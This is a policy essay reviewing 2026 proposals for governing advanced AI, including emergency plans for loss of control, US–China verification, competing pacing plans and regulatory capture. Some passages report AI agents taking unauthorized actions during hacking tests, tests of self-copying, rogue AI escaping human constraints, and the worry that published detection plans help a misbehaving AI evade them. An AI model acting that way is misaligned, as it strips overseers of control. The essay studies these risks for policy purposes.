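Generous and colleagues propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science" that would combine a large computer with a dedicated organisation inside the American national laboratories. The organisation would stay close to the laboratories' missions but be shielded from their established practices. Its staff would try out new ways of working with AI, while AI agents searched for weapons and weaknesses that an enemy's agents might also find. Generous and colleagues expect a short period between the creation of a powerful AI system and its spread to others, and hope the organisation could use that time to warn leaders.

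This depends on access to the best models. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues found that American defence organisations were largely unable to use them for many of their most important needs, because they lacked computing infrastructure and their procurement was slow. Generous and colleagues contrasted this with China, where they see close ties between AI companies and the armed forces. At the time, the executive branch and Congress were still discussing a national investment.

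A government that searches for new weapons also creates a collection of instructions for building them. A thief could steal the whole collection from one place, and a rival that learned of the work would struggle to tell whether it was for defence or attack. The laboratories' experience guarding nuclear secrets helps, but stolen code for a cyberattack may be ready to use, whereas someone who steals nuclear secrets still needs plutonium.

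The British government's AI Security Institute already does a narrower version of this work. It has built tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves without help. In August 2026 it published a report on agents that took unauthorized actions during hacking tests. Government laboratories that look for dangerous abilities need the same strong containment as the companies.

### Emergency plans for loss of control

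Chan and colleagues want plans for several kinds of AI emergency, including one in which people lose control of an AI system. Clark, summarising RAND's American strategy, calls these "break-glass plans". The details of such plans matter more than whether a document exists. Officials would need to know who can order a data centre to be taken off the network, how to reach its night staff if the phone system has failed, and which hospitals would lose access to their records as a result.

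Generous and colleagues add teams that train for such an emergency, and equipment put in place before one begins. They would also like to study rogue AI on an air-gapped machine in realistic conditions, so that responders have already seen something similar. They think all this requires legislation. These measures would also be valuable against an ordinary hacker, since the same people would have to disconnect the same machines.

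Publishing the plan could help a misbehaving AI evade it, because AI companies train models on public text, including descriptions of how people detect such AI and what they plan to do about it. Generous and colleagues compare this to handing an adversary one's war plans. But secrecy is also dangerous, because telephone companies and hospitals cannot rehearse a plan they have never seen, and citizens cannot object to emergency powers they do not know about. A sensible compromise would be to publish who may shut down what, and for how long, but keep the technical detection methods offline.

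Emergency powers would also make a coup easier, so Chan and colleagues pair them with safeguards on the government's own AI. Officials could publish the instructions that govern state AI systems and require those systems to obey the law. Citizens and civil society groups would get timely access to AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of state AI. Legislators, courts and opposition parties would need it too, since a parliament without AI cannot supervise a ministry that relies on it.

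### Living with frequent accidents

Most damage from AI may come from accidents too small to threaten a state. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson 2026), applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. In Perrow's theory, failures in a complicated system can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that trouble in one spreads before anyone can react, some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to systems that are already complicated and tightly coupled, so Jackson expects normal AI accidents too.

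Jackson concludes that countries should compete for the *net* benefit of AI, after subtracting the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose that AI brings two countries a gross benefit of 100 a year. Country A gets it two years earlier but loses 40 a year to accidents, while country B loses only 20. After *t* years, their totals are:

A: 60*t*

B: 80(*t* − 2)

B overtakes A after eight years. Jackson therefore treats resilience as valuable in every part of the competition with China, as well as for safety. This gives finance ministers a reason to pay for it even if they doubt that superintelligence is near. Companies, cities and power grid operators can do much of the work without a decision from a head of government. Jackson draws on civil defence and on American preparations for terrorism after September 11, 2001, and has in mind an AI version of the "See Something, Say Something"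 campaign, which asks the public to report suspicious activity.

Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

The argument is weakest for the most extreme outcomes. Jackson deliberately considers futures between abundance and catastrophe. In the calculation above, A's two-year lead gives it only two years of benefits. If A used those years to build much better AI, its gross benefit would keep growing and B might never catch up. The ability to recover quickly from accidents also doesn't help if one of them makes recovery impossible.

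Resilience also takes longer to build in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up attack and defence about equally in computing, where both consist of software. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. A country that wants spare vaccine factories has to build them before the intelligence explosion, so biological defences should come early in any plan.

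### Agreeing limits with rivals

A country that slows its own AI research worries about those that do not. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people need institutions that let them live with advanced AI and keep real control over their lives. They argue that rival powers need enough stability between them to build those institutions, and that this stability depends in turn on the institutions.

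The larger a country's lead in AI, the longer it can slow development before a rival catches up. If the United States is 12 months ahead of China and halves its speed while China keeps its pace, it loses half a month of lead every month, and China catches up after two years. If the lead is three months, China catches up after six months. Catching up may take longer if China advances mainly by copying American models, because its progress would slow when American progress does. Export controls on chips could delay it further, but would make an agreement with China harder to reach.

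Any agreement needs verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping its word. Inspectors would begin with chips, since advanced AI needs large numbers of them. Suppose a country declares 1,000 data halls and secretly uses ten for forbidden research. If inspectors visit 50 halls at random each month, they have about a 40 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten in the first month. Over six months, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

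That is less reassuring than it would be for a treaty on slow-moving weapons, because an AI project could achieve a great deal in six months. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise forbidden research and that the country has declared every hall. A computer training a permitted model looks much like one training a forbidden model. To tell them apart, inspectors would need records of what the chips did, in a form that does not reveal the company's methods or its customers' data. Chan and colleagues want governments to pay for research on this now. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification.

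Governments could take less ambitious steps sooner, such as telling each other about AI accidents, agreeing which early signs of an intelligence explosion to report, and making clear how they would respond if another country scaled up automated research. In September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It is the clearest American–Chinese mechanism so far for handling a crisis like the one in RAND's rogue-AI exercise, though it gives officials no way to verify what they are told.

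### Two complete plans

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress to give risk prevention time to keep up with capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation to achieve this. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one, so that AI could not build one generation after another without human scrutiny.

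Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The United States would talk to China about safety and keep its controls on chip exports.

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. In its "Plan A" scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The powers deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the others' computing power, an idea close to MAIM.

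| | Amodei's plan | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Slow the frontier so that safety work can keep up | Delay superintelligence until 2040 |
| Research | Private, but open to embedded evaluators | Public |
| Position of the leaders | American companies stay ahead of China | Dozens of companies catch up |
| China | Safety talks alongside export controls | A full agreement in 2029 |
| Enforcement | National law | Inspection and the threat to computing power |

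The two plans start from different views of the danger. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Larsen and colleagues expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI if the race continues. They think that even if the companies kept control, a handful of people would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. A speed limit alone would not prevent that, but publishing all research might, because nobody could then pull ahead in secret.

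Publication could also make a serious violation more likely by helping more companies reach the frontier. If each company there has a 1 per cent chance a year of seriously breaking the rules, the chance that at least one does so between 2029 and 2040 is about 28 per cent with three companies and about 96 per cent with 30. Plan A therefore relies heavily on inspectors and competitors noticing violations quickly, and on somebody being able to stop the violator. Publishing everything should help inspectors and competitors notice.

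The deal in Plan A may also come too late. Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028, before the deal is made. Larsen and colleagues admit that the deal comes "only in the nick of time" in their scenario and that they do not expect governments to carry it out. They wrote the scenario to test whether their policies are coherent when worked out in detail, and they invite others to test their own policies this way. Amodei's plan would benefit from such a test, which could include a Chinese company overtaking Anthropic during a 90-day wait.

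A government does not have to choose between the two plans yet, because embedded evaluators, tests and better measurement are useful under both. Plan A needs more of these evaluators. The plans differ on export controls and secrecy, since a country can't publish its research and also use it to stay ahead.

### Who gains from the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei's November plan of this, according to Axios. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers the commercial race dangerous and wants regulation, but also objects to letting the industry design it. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

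The charge fits some measures better than others. An audit that costs €50 million a year equals 0.1% of sales for a company with sales of €50 billion and half of sales for one with €100 million, so expensive rules protect large companies unless they apply only at the frontier. Controls on exports to China also hold back Anthropic's competitors. The charge fits a speed limit less well, because a limit binds the leader first and gives everyone behind it time to catch up. It also fits liability less well. In the essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the rules, and wants states to be free in most areas to go further than federal law.

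A law's text matters more than its sponsor's motives. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and federal law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. To block a model, the government would need the same evidence that a pause is supposed to give investigators time to collect.

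### What governments have done

The American government's main response to superintelligence in 2026 was a voluntary accord. President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed it on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) noted that it created no binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

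The accord could still be useful. Amodei reads it as encouraging companies across the industry to take steps similar to embedding evaluators, and Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. But a company that discovers an alarming acceleration can report it to its own board and carry on. Congress has had more concrete proposals about chips than about research. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that Amodei supports, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such bills affect what rivals can build, not how quickly American companies automate their own research.

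Binding rules on AI companies have come from elsewhere. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI, and in July the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chan and colleagues list all three among the rules that reveal too little about the automation of research. A regulator could close that gap by requiring companies to add a few figures to reports they already have to write, which would be much easier than creating a new agency.

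China's government has also promised legislation. In November 2026 the Chinese outlet ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency would speed up work on AI law and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. The report contains little about a speed limit, and product standards may not cover research inside companies. The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

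An essay in the Communist Party's own journal does not bind the Chinese government, and Chinese companies may follow the government's industrial plans instead. But the essay is evidence about whether Beijing fears a shared catastrophe, and cooperation depends on that fear in the game-theory models of the race. American negotiators can now quote the essay and ask what Beijing would let inspectors see.
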